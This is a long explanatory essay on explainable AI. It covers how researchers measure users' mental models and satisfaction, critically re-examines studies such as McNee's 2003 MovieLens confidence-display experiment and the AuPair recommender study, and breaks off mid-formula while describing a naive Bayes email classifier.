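# Does showing users how an intelligent system reasons improve their mental models, and why can it make them less satisfied?

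## Mental models, transparency and how researchers measure them

Many machine learning systems can show users something of how they reached an output. A music service may name the artist that prompted a recommendation, a diagnostic tool may highlight the part of an X-ray that most influenced its output, and a chatbot may write several paragraphs of reasoning before it answers. The field that builds and tests such displays is called explainable AI, or XAI. Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan (2020), in *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*, describe the hope behind much of this work, which is that explanations improve users' understanding of the system and that better understanding improves the experience of using it.

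That hope raises two questions. Does seeing a system's reasoning give people a better understanding of how it works, and why might some of them like the system less afterwards? Understanding and satisfaction can change independently, but a study that measured one thing is often cited later as evidence about another.

Eiband, Buschek and Hussmann (2021), in *How to Support Users in Understanding Intelligent Systems?*, drew on 222 papers and found that researchers often use "transparency", "explainability", "intelligibility" and several other terms interchangeably, while assuming quite different things about users. The most useful definition of transparency for comparing studies is the broadest one, which covers any information users get about how a system reaches its outputs, including automatic explanations, confidence figures, lessons from a human instructor and written reasoning.

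### Mental models

A mental model is a person's internal picture of how something works, used to explain and predict what it does. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a novice who believes that a computer displays whatever she types and remembers it once she presses "save". Even this simple model lets her correctly predict that she will lose her work if she switches the machine off before saving.

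She has a functional mental model, because she knows how to use the computer without knowing how it works inside. A structural mental model also includes how and why it works. Someone with a structural model knows that unsaved text is held in memory that empties when the power goes out, and that saving writes a copy to the disk. This knowledge helps when something unusual happens. If the program crashes and then offers a recovered document, only the person with the structural model has reason to guess that the program had been saving copies automatically.

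People's mental models are often messy. *Measures for explainable AI*, a 2023 review of evaluation methods, describes "knowledge shields", the arguments learners use to protect a simple and misleading understanding from correction. Knowledge of a system also comes in several kinds. Eiband and colleagues distinguish between knowing why a particular film appeared on the screen, knowing how the underlying model handles viewing histories, and knowing how to correct a bad recommendation. A user can become much better at correcting the system while learning almost nothing about how it works, so a study's results depend heavily on which kind of knowledge it tests.

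### Soundness and completeness

An explanation can fall short in soundness, which is how truthful each part of it is about the actual system, or in completeness, which is how much of the system it covers. Kulesza and colleagues borrowed both terms from formal logic. They describe soundness as "nothing but the truth" and completeness as "the whole truth".

The researchers' own music recommender shows how an explanation can be accurate without being complete, and vice versa. The recommender first found the 15 listeners whose tastes overlapped most with the user's and took artists from them. Then 100 decision trees, each a short series of tests on features such as tempo, energy and loudness, voted on which songs by those artists the user would like. One version of the explanation showed all 15 listeners, a flow chart of the whole procedure and a confidence figure. It covered nearly everything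 but misdescribed how the songs were chosen, because it accounted for each song by a single feature taken from a much simpler model trained to imitate the trees. Another version accurately showed some of the real trees but included only five of the 15 listeners and left out the flow chart and confidence figure.

Dodge and Burnett (2020) point out in *Position* that soundness and completeness are matters of degree, and that a designer can sacrifice one to make an explanation look convincing. They discuss a system that predicts whether an offender will reoffend and supports each prediction with similar past cases. Sometimes the system predicts that someone will reoffend, but the explanation shows that only 20 of 80 similar people did. The explanation is unsound because the classifier doesn't work by comparing similar cases. Dodge and Burnett then propose a deliberately bad fix, mentioning only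 the 20 who reoffended. This removes the contradiction but makes the explanation less complete.

Soundness and completeness also describe a user's mental model. A listener who believes that the recommender weighs a song's release date, when it does not, has an unsound model. The model is incomplete if the listener knows that the recommender uses tempo and loudness but not that it also uses data about other listeners. Eiband and colleagues treat relevance as a separate quality, because a perfectly accurate account may contain nothing that helps someone use the system.

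### What a system can show

The table sets out the main kinds of information, with a music recommender as the example throughout.

| What the user sees | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | What does the system take into account? | A list of features: tempo, energy, loudness, key |
| Overview of the procedure | How does it work in general? | A flow chart from favourite artists to similar listeners to songs |
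| Reason for one output | Why this song? | Its loudness falls in a range common among songs that similar listeners play |
| Reason another output is absent | Why not that song? | None of the similar listeners plays the artist |
| Confidence | How sure is the system? | 93 of the 100 trees voted for the song |
| Written reasoning | What did the model write on the way to its answer? | A paragraph in which a chatbot weighs the request before it names a song |

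Mohseni and colleagues add three more: what would happen if the input changed, what the user would have to change to get a different output, and which similar cases get the same output. They also distinguish global explanations, which describe the whole model, from local ones, which cover a single output. This distinction matters for mental models. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, reviewed evaluations with human participants and found that most offered local justifications, which left people to work out the general rule for themselves.

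Researchers have studied confidence figures since at least 2003, when a study examined displays in a recommender system. Written reasoning is a newer subject. Kulesza and colleagues could choose how sound their explanations were because they had built the recommender and knew what its trees did. But a reasoning trace, the text a language model writes before its final answer, does not necessarily record how the model computed that answer, so researchers have to find out how sound it is.

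### Testing what users understand

Comprehension questions are the most direct test of a user's mental model. Researchers can ask whether a music recommender uses tempo, or whose listening it compares with the user's, and score the answers against the real system. But the questions cover only what the researchers thought to ask, and a question that mentions tempo also hints that tempo may matter. Users may also repeat a sentence from the explanation without being able to use it.

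Some researchers therefore score performance on a task. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had people practise choosing the best age to file for US Social Security benefits, some of them with explanations after each attempt, and then gave everyone ten new cases without help. The score was the number of years between a person's answer and the best one, which is hard to fake. However, it measures how well people learned the subject the system models, which is not quite the same as understanding the system.

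In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define forward simulation as a task in which a person sees an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Suppose a model labels photographs correctly 90 per cent of the time. A participant who knows nothing about the model can match it on 90 per cent of the items by correctly naming what is in each photograph. To account for this, researchers can fill the test with the model's mistakes, or they can measure how well people predict the model before and after they see explanations, as in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020).

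The definition of a related task, counterfactual simulation, has changed. Doshi-Velez and Kim had people say what must change in the input to produce a different output. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), people instead see an input, its output and an explanation, and then predict the output for an altered input. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) formalizes this version. A reader who has seen one explained case holds a mental model *h*: *X* → *O* ∪ {⊥}, where *X* is the set of possible inputs and *O* the set of possible outputs. For a new input *x′*, *h*(*x′*) is the output the reader expects, or ⊥ if the reader cannot tell. A good explanation is general, meaning it also reveals how the model treats unseen inputs, and precise, meaning the reader's expectations match what the model does.

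Precision and generality look like soundness and completeness, except that they concern only behaviour. A user could in principle predict every output and still be wrong about the mechanism. Dodge and Burnett also describe several practical problems from their own experience with prediction tasks. Some decisions are so easy that almost everyone predicts them without help, and others are so hard that almost nobody does, so neither kind helps distinguish a good explanation from a bad one. If there are four options, participants who guess will be right a quarter of the time. If there are thousands, researchers have to decide which wrong answers deserve partial credit. Participants also see little of the system's behaviour. In one of Dodge and Burnett's studies, they saw 14 decisions in a two-hour session, made by an agent that had trained for 30,000 episodes.

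Researchers can instead let users explain the system in their own words and code their statements. After each song, Kulesza and colleagues asked users why the system had recommended it, transcribed the replies and marked each statement as correct, incorrect or an admission of not knowing. The mental model score was the number of correct statements minus the number of incorrect ones, converted to a scale from 0 to 10. An earlier experiment with a recommender called AuPair used a different formula. Coding statements can reveal beliefs that researchers would not have thought to ask about in a questionnaire. However, it also gives higher scores to people who talk a lot and happen to be right, and before conversion to the scale, five correct and five incorrect statements earn the same score as saying nothing. Because two people may code the same transcript differently, the researchers first compared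 their codes on a sample and found an overlap of 83 per cent.

*Measures for explainable AI* recommends using more than one of these tests, since a person may do well on one and badly on another.

### Asking users what they think

Felt understanding is how well users say they understand a system. It is easy to collect but a poor substitute for a test, because people can overestimate how well they understand a complicated mechanism until someone asks them to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues examine whether explanations of single outputs produce this illusion in non-technical users.

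Satisfaction is users' own rating of how pleased they are with a system or its outputs. The field's well-known term "explanation satisfaction" means something else. *Measures for explainable AI* defines it as the degree to which users feel that they sufficiently understand the system, which is the same as felt understanding, and warns that a satisfied person's understanding may be flawed. The accompanying scale has seven items, such as whether the explanation has enough detail and seems complete. One is about whether the explanation is satisfying, but none is about whether the user likes the system. Dodge and Burnett therefore have to specify when they mean satisfaction "in the colloquial sense".

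A rating should specify what is being rated, because a listener may enjoy the songs, find the explanations tedious and resent the hour spent on the experiment. People may also rate an explanation highly just because they were given one. To check for this, Shymanski and colleagues included "placebic" explanations, which look explanatory but contain no new information. Without such a comparison, it is hard to tell whether a high rating reflects the explanation's content.

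Trust concerns whether users believe the system's outputs and would act on them. Researchers measure it with questionnaires or by watching whether people follow the advice. The questionnaires sometimes measure other things too. The trust scale in *Measures for explainable AI* includes the item "I like using the system for decision making", which is at least partly about satisfaction. Kulesza and colleagues based their trust score on two questions, whether the explanations were accurate and whether they included everything important. That score measures trust in the explanations, and a person could trust those completely while thinking the recommendations were terrible.

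Perceived accuracy, the user's impression of how often the system is right, is a narrower measure. Mohseni and colleagues discuss it under the heading of trust. For music recommendations it may be similar to satisfaction, since a correct recommendation is more or less one the listener enjoys. It is not similar for loan decisions, because an applicant can accept that a refusal was accurate and still be unhappy with it.

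Many of the papers cited on "satisfaction" measured trust or perceived accuracy. Mohseni and colleagues' table of 42 papers has separate columns for satisfaction and trust, and several papers are marked under trust but not satisfaction. Anyone who wants to know whether transparency makes users less satisfied has to check which question participants answered.

The last common instrument is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, a workload questionnaire that Sandra Hart developed at NASA in the 1980s. Users rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration, and a weighted average of these ratings gives the overall workload. Kulesza and colleagues sensibly used the items on mental demand, effort and frustration to estimate how hard it was for people to attend to explanations. Mueller and colleagues found that some studies had used the questionnaire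 as an indirect measure of mental models, which is much harder to defend because high mental demand may mean that a user is confused or that she is working out how the system operates. Frustration is closer to dissatisfaction, but the task or time pressure may be causing it.

### Change, improvement and satisfaction

Three claims about transparency are easily confused: that it changes users' mental models, that it improves them, and that it makes users more satisfied. Each needs its own evidence. To show change, a researcher needs people's beliefs before and after an explanation, or a comparison group that saw none, whether or not the beliefs are true. To show improvement, the researcher also needs a standard to score the beliefs against. That is easy to provide for a recommender built in the laboratory. For a commercial ranking algorithm or a large language model, nobody outside the company,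 and perhaps nobody inside it, can fully explain the mechanism, so the best available test may be whether users can predict the system's outputs. To show greater satisfaction, ratings with a suitable comparison are enough, but they don't show whether users' mental models changed or improved.

Suppose a listener reads that the recommender chose a song for its loudness, when the trees had used several features. Her mental model becomes less accurate, though she may be delighted to have such a clear reason. Another listener learns from a sound explanation that the service matches her with 15 strangers and ignores lyrics, which she had assumed it considered. She now understands the service better and may well think less of it.

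Mueller and colleagues describe the evaluation framework of the explainable AI programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency. In this framework, explanations should improve users' mental models and performance, which should in turn lead to appropriate trust. Appropriate trust can mean less trust, because someone who has learned where a system fails should rely on it less in those cases. Researchers who recorded only her average trust rating would count this improvement as a worse outcome.

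## Studies that compare experienced users with new ones

Someone who has used a system for years reads an explanation of it differently from a newcomer, because she has habits and usually a theory of why the system behaves as it does, and she has to fit the explanation in with what she already believes. Some papers on explainable AI state that experienced users may become less satisfied as a system becomes more transparent, but the citations lead back to a single 2003 experiment that tested a narrower claim. If the broader claim were true, it would be a problem for companies, because regular users are the people they most want to keep.

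### The citation trail

*Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012) notes in its review of earlier work that transparency can make people more satisfied with recommender systems, but that "experienced users' satisfaction may actually decrease as a result of more transparency". This claim is background to the paper's study of the AuPair music recommender, not a finding. The study could hardly have tested it, because AuPair was a new prototype with no experienced users.

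Kulesza and colleagues cite only one source for the sentence, an experiment that McNee, Lam and colleagues (2003) described in *Confidence Displays and Training in Recommender Systems*. They also cite it a little earlier for a different point, that explicit instruction about a system's new features can make its reasoning transparent and help people build mental models. They counted the training as a form of transparency, which probably explains why they cite an experiment about training for a later sentence that mentions only transparency.

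The claim reappears almost word for word in a paper by Kim, Koh and colleagues (2020), *Improved Explanatory Efficacy on Human Affect and Workload Through Interactive Process*. The paper is about using EEG, which records electrical activity from the scalp, to judge how well explanations work in a film recommender, and none of its three research questions concerns experience. Kim and colleagues cite the 2003 experiment directly, although their reference list gives the first author's surname as "Shyong", the first name of the second author, Shyong Lam. Several neighbouring sentences also follow *Tell Me More?* closely, including a remark that researchers have yet to investigate fully how mental models relate to satisfaction. Both papers therefore rely on the same experiment for this claim.

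Kim and colleagues also cite the experiment by McNee and colleagues as evidence that users may change their mental models when a system makes its reasoning transparent. *Tell Me More?* cites a different study, from 2010, for that statement. In their abstract, McNee and colleagues mention whether people understood the new display, but not how they thought the recommender worked.

### What happened in 2003

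McNee and colleagues used MovieLens, a website that recommends films by collaborative filtering, which predicts what one person will like from the ratings of many others. They added a display of the system's confidence in each recommendation. They wanted to know whether people would use it and whether a little training would help.

*Investigating Confidence Displays for Top-N Recommendations*, by Shani, Rokach and colleagues, gives the fullest later description. The display showed dice beside a film's title, one for low risk and two for high risk. Risk depended on how much data the system had about the film, so one with only a handful of ratings counted as risky. Participants chose a film to watch in each of three scenarios, which called for seeking risk, being neutral about it or avoiding it. Their choices suggest they understood the dice reasonably well. They looked for films with dice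 in the risk-seeking scenario and avoided them in the risk-averse one. In the neutral scenario, they asked for more information about the risky films but tended not to pick them.

According to the abstract, people with minimal training used the display better than people with none. Novices were less likely than experienced users to notice the display, understand it or use it. The abstract also reports that training experienced users about the display "greatly reduced user satisfaction", but it gives no group sizes, rating scale or figure for the drop.

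Later accounts of the experiment disagree about its findings on user satisfaction. The table compares the abstract with the description by Shani and colleagues and a shorter one by Cramer, Evers and colleagues (2008) in *The effects of transparency on trust*.

| | McNee and colleagues, abstract | Cramer and colleagues | Shani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the display on satisfaction | Named as a hope, with no result | Satisfaction rose | No change in attitude to MovieLens |
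| Effect of training on experienced users' satisfaction | Large fall | Fall | Not mentioned |
| Participants | Novice and experienced users | Includes more experienced users | Experienced MovieLens users |

The abstract says that a confidence metric "has the potential to improve user satisfaction", but gives this as a reason for running the experiment. Cramer and colleagues may have been referring to a result in the body of the paper, or they may have mistaken this reason for a finding. The account by Shani and colleagues is compatible with the abstract if the groups differed in a way that the average didn't show. For example, satisfaction could have fallen among trained experienced users and risen slightly among everyone else.

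Shani and colleagues also report that trained users saw more value in the confidence display and thought the recommendations were more accurate when it was present. If that was also true of the experienced users, then training made the recommendations seem better even though it made the site less pleasing. The experienced users would then have been unhappy about something other than the quality of the films.

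### From a lesson about dice to "more transparency"

A confidence display counts as transparency in the broad sense, and so does a lesson about one. The sentence in *Tell Me More?* therefore has some basis, but it covers far more than the experiment did. The dice showed how much data MovieLens had about a film, but not whose ratings the site had compared with the user's or how it had turned those ratings into a prediction. A user could learn to read the dice perfectly without changing their idea of how the recommender worked. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people become less satisfied when they acquire a better structural mental model.

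The phrase "more transparency" also suggests that the additional information caused the drop. But McNee and colleagues compared how well people used the display with and without training, so the untrained participants must have had the display too. The trained users also had a lesson, which can annoy people for reasons that have little to do with transparency. Those who know a site well may resent being taught how to use it. The lesson may also have drawn their attention to warnings on films they would otherwise have happily chosen. Or it may have disrupted a theory of how the site worked that had served them well, which is the explanation closest to the later claim. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need a control group of experienced users who took an equally long lesson on an unrelated topic, such as how to edit a profile.

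There is also a gap in the comparison between experienced and new users. Let *S* stand for average satisfaction. To show that experience makes people react worse to training, a study needs this result:

*S*(experienced, trained) − *S*(experienced, untrained) < *S*(new, trained) − *S*(new, untrained)

McNee and colleagues report in their abstract that training made experienced users much less satisfied, but they don't give the result for new users there. If new users' satisfaction fell just as much, the drop would have nothing to do with experience. The abstract's wording suggests that experienced users were the exception, and I would guess that the study did find a contrast, but this is weak evidence for a general claim.

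Experience in this study meant earlier use of one website, which researchers cannot assign at random. People who stay with a film site for a long time are probably keen on films and already fairly pleased with the site, so their ratings have more room to fall. Shani and colleagues noticed that the experienced users clicked on risky films many times, and suspected that these participants were more interested in the study than in completing their tasks. They also suggested a simpler reason, that regular users had probably seen the safe recommendations during ordinary visits and had only the risky ones left to explore.

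### Later experiments with confidence displays

Cramer and colleagues tested a confidence display on people choosing artworks. Their recommender learned from a person's ratings of some artworks and suggested others with similar features. Sixty participants each used one of three versions. One gave no explanation, another explained each recommendation, and the third showed its level of confidence that the user would be interested.

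The certainty rating changed neither trust nor acceptance, which here means whether people would use the system and its recommendations. Explaining the reasons increased acceptance of the recommendations but not trust in the system. With 60 people spread over three versions, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. Still, the result for the certainty rating fits the account in which the dice alone left people's attitude to MovieLens unchanged. The experiment doesn't bear directly on the drop among trained experienced users, because its groups differed in the version they used rather than in experience, and because acceptance and satisfaction are different measures.

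Shani and colleagues first tested whether people can read confidence displays at all. They designed 11 of them, including an arrow, a traffic light, a fuel gauge, a row of bars like a phone's signal indicator, and a range of coloured stars. Then they showed 32 engineering students a series of song recommendations and asked how confident the system was in each. The students did best with the arrow and the fuel gauge. They did worst with the range of stars, possibly because it looked like an ordinary five-star rating. Prior experience may have been a handicap here, because people used to star ratings have to set aside the usual meaning to read stars as a margin of error.

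After the students saw an explanation of every display, they repeated the test, and 26 of them finished it. Scores improved significantly for only three of the 11 displays: the fuel gauge, the star range and a table that listed a confidence figure for every possible rating. There was little sign that a lesson helped with the other displays. A designer who picks a familiar symbol may be able to leave the lesson out, which matters if lessons can also make regular users less satisfied.

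A second study, with 160 participants, tested how the displays affected people's judgement. Participants decided whether suggested tags were relevant to a photograph, or whether suggested films were relevant to another film. Only some suggestions came with a confidence display. Across nearly 11,000 judgements, the displays made no real difference to accuracy, but they tended to slow people down. For example, when participants correctly recognized relevant tags, they took more than 30 seconds with any of the displays and less than 25 without one.

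This study also included a small experiment on experience. Half the participants saw confidence displays from the start, while the other half judged suggestions without them until midway through. In a tenth of the queries, Shani and colleagues put a high confidence rating beside a poor suggestion. Participants who had practised without the displays tended to judge the suggestion on its merits and reject it, while those who had seen displays all along were more likely to believe the rating.

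Participants answered about 23 queries each on average, so this "experience" amounted to perhaps a dozen screens, which is a poor substitute for years of using a site. But unlike in the MovieLens comparison, the researchers decided who got the displays early, so enthusiasm for films is an unlikely explanation for the difference. The result also suggests that established users may keep judging for themselves and give a new display less weight, rather than become annoyed by it.

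At the end, 22 per cent of participants said the displays had helped, 36 per cent said they had helped somewhat and 42 per cent said they had not. More than half saw some value in the displays, even though the displays had not made them more accurate. This question was the closest the study came to measuring satisfaction, and Shani and colleagues do not compare the two groups' answers. To retest the 2003 result, a study would have to train some established users of a system, leave others untrained, and ask both groups how satisfied they were. Neither Shani and colleagues nor Cramer and colleagues did this.

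### Expertise in the subject

Experience with a system is easy to confuse with expertise in its subject. Someone who uses MovieLens every evening may know little about cinema. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, complain that very few studies of explainable AI consider how people's knowledge of the domain affects their understanding of an explanation. They give the example of a trainee doctor and an experienced consultant. Both are novices with a hospital's new diagnostic tool, but they are likely to get quite different things from its explanations.

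Hepenstal, Zhang and Wong (2023), in *The Impact of System Transparency on Analytical Reasoning*, studied people who were experts in their work but new to the system. They recruited ten intelligence analysts from the British police, the National Crime Agency, the military and the prison service, each with at least three years' full-time experience in a role involving network analysis. The system, Pan, answers questions about an investigation in ordinary language. The analysts had to work out who probably owned a mobile phone that had sent a known criminal the message "I'll buy the gun".

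All ten analysts saw a network graph of the people, phones and organizations behind each answer. Five could also read descriptions of the goals and limits of the processes Pan had used. The study therefore compared some transparency with more transparency, which is the comparison the claim about experienced users is supposed to be about.

The extra descriptions mattered because Pan searched in different ways for questions that sound alike. If an analyst asked which vehicles a person owned, Pan looked for direct links. If she asked which vehicles were connected to the person, it looked for the shortest chain of links, up to three steps long. An analyst who did not know about the limit could take an empty answer to mean that no connection existed, when one might have been four steps away.

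Hepenstal and colleagues transcribed what the analysts said and counted the remarks per ten minutes that showed understanding or misunderstanding, separating remarks about how Pan worked from remarks about the case. The analysts with the extra descriptions showed more understanding of the system (p = 0.042) and less misunderstanding of it (p = 0.005). They also had fewer pauses of over three minutes between questions (p = 0.009). The two groups did not differ significantly in how well they understood the case. All the analysts reached a plausible answer, but those with the extra descriptions did so faster.

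The groups were very small, with five people each, and the tests were one-tailed, meaning that they could detect a difference only in the direction the researchers expected. A two-tailed test would double the p-values, raising the one for understanding to 0.084, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The understanding scores may also partly reflect vocabulary. For example, saying that a suspect had a "shortest path connection" to an organized crime group counted as understanding the system, and analysts who had read descriptions of Pan's processes may have picked up such terms from them. Vocabulary is less likely to explain the drop in misunderstanding, since borrowed terms don't prevent mistakes.

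The study gives some reason to doubt that experts are generally better off knowing less about how a system reasons. Hepenstal and colleagues contrasted their hypothesis with earlier concerns that transparency might harm insight by giving people too much to think about, and their analysts showed no sign of slowing down. But none of their five hypotheses was about satisfaction.

The study had no group of novices either. But in an earlier trial, the researchers had found that people with little experience of network analysis misread the graph even when they understood what the system was doing. This matters when comparing experts with beginners, because a beginner may have a sound mental model of the system and still be confused or frustrated because she lacks the skill to read its output.

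None of these experiments compared people who knew about AI with people who did not, so we can learn little from them about the effect of that knowledge. Comparing results across studies is also risky, because only one of the 62 people who used AuPair reported any familiarity with computer science, while the first group that Shani and colleagues tested were all fourth-year engineering students. Those students could read most of the displays without a lesson, whereas people on MovieLens made better use of the dice after some training. This may be because gauges and arrows are clearer than dice, or because engineers are unusually good at reading gauges.

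## Experiments that explain a system and then test understanding

*Tell Me More?*, which repeated the claim about experienced users, also reports its own experiment, which bears more directly on whether people like a system less once they understand it. Kulesza and colleagues taught about half of their participants how a music recommender worked and left the rest to figure it out. After five days of ordinary use, they measured both groups' understanding of the recommender and satisfaction with it.

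### The AuPair experiment

The recommender, AuPair, played music over the internet. A user started a station by naming an artist, and AuPair picked music by similar artists from a library of more than 36,000 songs. She could rate a song, say it was too mellow, tell the station to prefer or avoid certain descriptive words, or rule out a decade. The researchers call these corrections debugging, since only the listener can tell when the recommender has misjudged her taste.

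The researchers randomly assigned 62 people aged 18 to 35 to two groups. Everyone had the same 15-minute tutorial on how to use AuPair. The 30 people in the taught group then had another 15 minutes on how it worked. For example, everyone heard that AuPair looks for similar artists, but only the taught group learned that it finds them with tf-idf, a formula from text search that gives a word more weight if it is common in descriptions of one artist and rare in descriptions of the others. The taught group also learned that the descriptions came from sources including music charts and Facebook pages, and how AuPair extracted acoustic features from the audio files. The researchers then asked everyone to use the website for at least two hours over the following days and to come back on Day 5.

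On Day 1 and again on Day 5, participants answered six multiple-choice questions. Each question set a goal, such as getting a station to play more artists like the Beatles, and asked which of four actions would best achieve it. Participants also said how many of the options they could rule out, which gave a confidence value from 1 to 4. The soundness score combined the two:

soundness = *r*₁*k*₁ + *r*₂*k*₂ + … + *r*₆*k*₆

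Here *r* is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and *k* is the confidence value, so scores run from −24 to +24. Suppose a listener gets four questions right with confidence values of 4, 4, 3 and 2, and two wrong with values of 3 and 1. Her score is 13 − 4 = 9. If she had been fully confident in both wrong answers, her score would have been 13 − 8 = 5.

A score of zero is better than guessing would earn on average. A person who guesses every answer will get about a quarter of them right and average −3 if she admits that she is guessing, or −12 if she is fully confident each time.

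The questions were about what a user should do, so someone with a good functional model could answer them without knowing much about the mechanism. The lesson also prepared people for these questions, because the researchers had planned it by going through each action a user could take and describing how the recommender would respond. A high score therefore shows that people remembered the lesson and could apply it, but not necessarily that they could explain why the recommender chose a surprising song.

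The taught group scored higher on Day 1 (p = 0.004) and on Day 5 (p < 0.001). The results were nearly identical without the confidence values, so the taught group was not just more confident. Neither group's average changed significantly over the five days, so the effect of 15 minutes of teaching lasted, and hours of use had no measurable effect. The lack of improvement with use is not very surprising, because AuPair never explained its choices and so gave the untaught group little to learn from.

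Felt understanding changed differently. On Day 1, the untaught group rated their confidence in their own account of the system at 4.5 out of 7, compared with 5.6 in the taught group. By Day 5, the untaught group's rating had risen to 5.25 and the taught group's had slipped to 5.3, and the difference between them was not significant. Kulesza and colleagues suggest that the untaught participants had convinced themselves that they were right. However, they tested only the gap between the groups on each day, not whether the untaught group's rise was significant, and a person who makes only two cautious statements about a system may have good reason to be confident in both. Still, anyone who measured only felt understanding on Day 5 would have wrongly concluded that the effect of the lesson had worn off.

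### Satisfaction with the playlists

At the end of the study, participants rated how satisfied they were with AuPair's playlists. The table shows how these ratings related to other measures.

| Satisfaction compared with | Result | p |
|---|---|---|
| Having had the extra lesson | No significant difference | 0.129 |
| Soundness score on Day 5 | R² = 0.02 | 0.272 |
| Improvement in soundness from Day 1 to Day 5 | R² = 0.06 | 0.053 |
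| Feeling that the effort of adjusting AuPair was worth it | r = 0.73 | < 0.001 |
| Number of adjustments and checks made | r = −0.13 | 0.293 |

The lesson made no significant difference to satisfaction, but with 62 people this is weak evidence that it had no effect. An experiment of this size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations, and a smaller chance of detecting anything less. Kulesza and colleagues don't give the two groups' averages, but the signs of their t statistics may indicate which group was less satisfied. The statistic is negative in their tests of soundness, where the taught group scored higher, and positive, at 1.53, for satisfaction. If they subtracted the groups in the same order each time, the taught group was less satisfied by roughly 0.4 standard deviations. The direction of that gap is inferred only from a sign, and chance could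 easily produce a gap of that size, but the experiment cannot rule out that the lesson made people somewhat less satisfied.

The paper's positive conclusion depends on a link between improvement in the soundness of participants' mental models and their satisfaction. In the results section, Kulesza and colleagues call improvement "marginally predictive" of satisfaction, which is fair for a p-value of 0.053. They drop the qualifier in the conclusion, and in the abstract they write that the people who improved most were "significantly more likely to make the recommender operate to their satisfaction". Improvement accounted for 6 per cent of the variation in satisfaction, so even if the link is real, nearly all of the variation came from other factors.

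Improvement is also different from understanding. A listener whose score goes from −8 to 2 has improved more than one who goes from 14 to 15 and would, on this result, be more satisfied, even though the second listener understands AuPair far better. That would be hard to explain if understanding itself made people satisfied. Since the group averages hardly moved, some participants' gains must have roughly cancelled out others' losses, and some of these changes were probably due to luck in guessing.

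The strongest correlation in the table, between participants' satisfaction with their playlists and whether they thought the result was worth the effort of adjusting AuPair, is the least informative. The result was the playlists, so someone who likes her playlists will tend to say yes to both questions. This correlation is also the only one of the nine results in the paper's main table of tests that would remain significant after a strict correction for running nine tests.

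Kulesza and colleagues argue that better understanding led to better adjustments, which led to better playlists. They considered the opposite possibility, that people learned by making adjustments, but argue against it because understanding improved more with the number of adjustments and checks in the taught group (r = 0.39) but not in the untaught group (r = 0.01). However, the same pattern would appear if people who already know what to look for learn more from each adjustment, as they may. The groups were also small, and a direct comparison of the two correlations gives a p-value of about 0.13. Adjustments also may not have been what made people satisfied, since those who made more of them were not more satisfied.

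Musical taste may also have affected the results, because AuPair had only about 5,300 artists, while Pandora, a commercial service, had over 80,000. A listener whose favourite artists were in the library would have got good playlists quickly, seen her adjustments work and felt the effort was worthwhile. One participant thought the system "excellent" but wanted more music.

Participants also picked words to describe AuPair from a list of 118 adjectives. The taught group's choices were slightly more positive, but not significantly. Among the negative words, untaught participants chose "confusing", "complex" and "overwhelming", while taught participants chose "simplistic", "annoying" and "frustrating". It is difficult to call a recommender simplistic without some idea of how it works, so the lesson may have replaced one kind of dissatisfaction with another, a change that an average rating would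 not show.

### Explanations during use

The AuPair lesson covered the whole system and came before people used it. Lim, Dey and Avrahami tested local explanations, each covering a single output, in *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems* (2009). More than 200 people saw examples of a system's behaviour with different types of explanation and then took a test on how it worked. People who saw "why" explanations, which give the reason for an output, understood the system better and trusted it more. People who saw "why not" explanations, which give the reason a different output did not occur, understood it less well but still did adequately on the test.

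In *Explanatory Debugging*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2010) used both types in a preliminary study with nine students. The students read interview-style transcripts in which each segment had a label, such as "seeking information", and were told that a computer had chosen the labels. Before seeing any explanations, only one student thought the computer considered how words or segments related to each other. Afterwards, seven did. In fact, a researcher had labelled the transcripts by hand, and the team had then changed 30 per cent of the labels at random. The explanations changed the students' mental models but could not have made them more accurate, because the program they described did not exist.

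For the main experiment, the researchers built a real labelling program, AutoCoder, and had 74 people each try two of its four versions. The basic version gave reasons for its labels and let users add their own. The second also showed more of the program's logic, including explanations based on what was missing, such as the absence of a question mark. The third added to the basic version by showing how confident the program was in each label and how often it used each one. The fourth had all of these features.

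Participants reported significantly more frustration, mental demand and effort with the version that added only logic. All four versions, including the basic one, explained their decisions, so the study compared some explanation with more, although the AuPair paper by Kulesza and colleagues describes the result as an effect of explaining a system's decisions during use. The amount of information does not fully account for the result, since people liked the version with everything better than the one that added only logic.

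The content of the explanations seems to have bothered people. Many had trouble seeing how the absence of something could affect a label, and one called these explanations "very confusing". Similarly, "why not" explanations may be harder to learn from because the user has to reason about something that did not happen.

Users' corrections significantly improved the program only in the version with confidence and label frequencies. With that version, the program's accuracy score rose by 18 per cent on average, but individual results ranged from a loss of 33 per cent to a gain of 204 per cent. In the other versions, many corrections did more harm than good. The researchers asked people how they thought AutoCoder made its decisions but reported no scores for their answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the frustrated users learned anything about how it worked.

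### Letting users correct what they see

In explanatory debugging, the system explains each prediction and the user corrects the explanation. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, tested a fuller version of this idea with EluciDebug. It looked like an email program and sorted messages about hockey and baseball into folders. Forty people used the full program. Another 37 used a version without explanations and could train the program only by moving messages to the right folder.

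The researchers chose a simple classifier, multinomial naive Bayes, partly because they could explain it almost completely. It scores each folder *c* for a message *d* like this:

Pr(*c* | *d*) ∝ Pr(*c*) × ∏ Pr(*w* | *c*)^*f*

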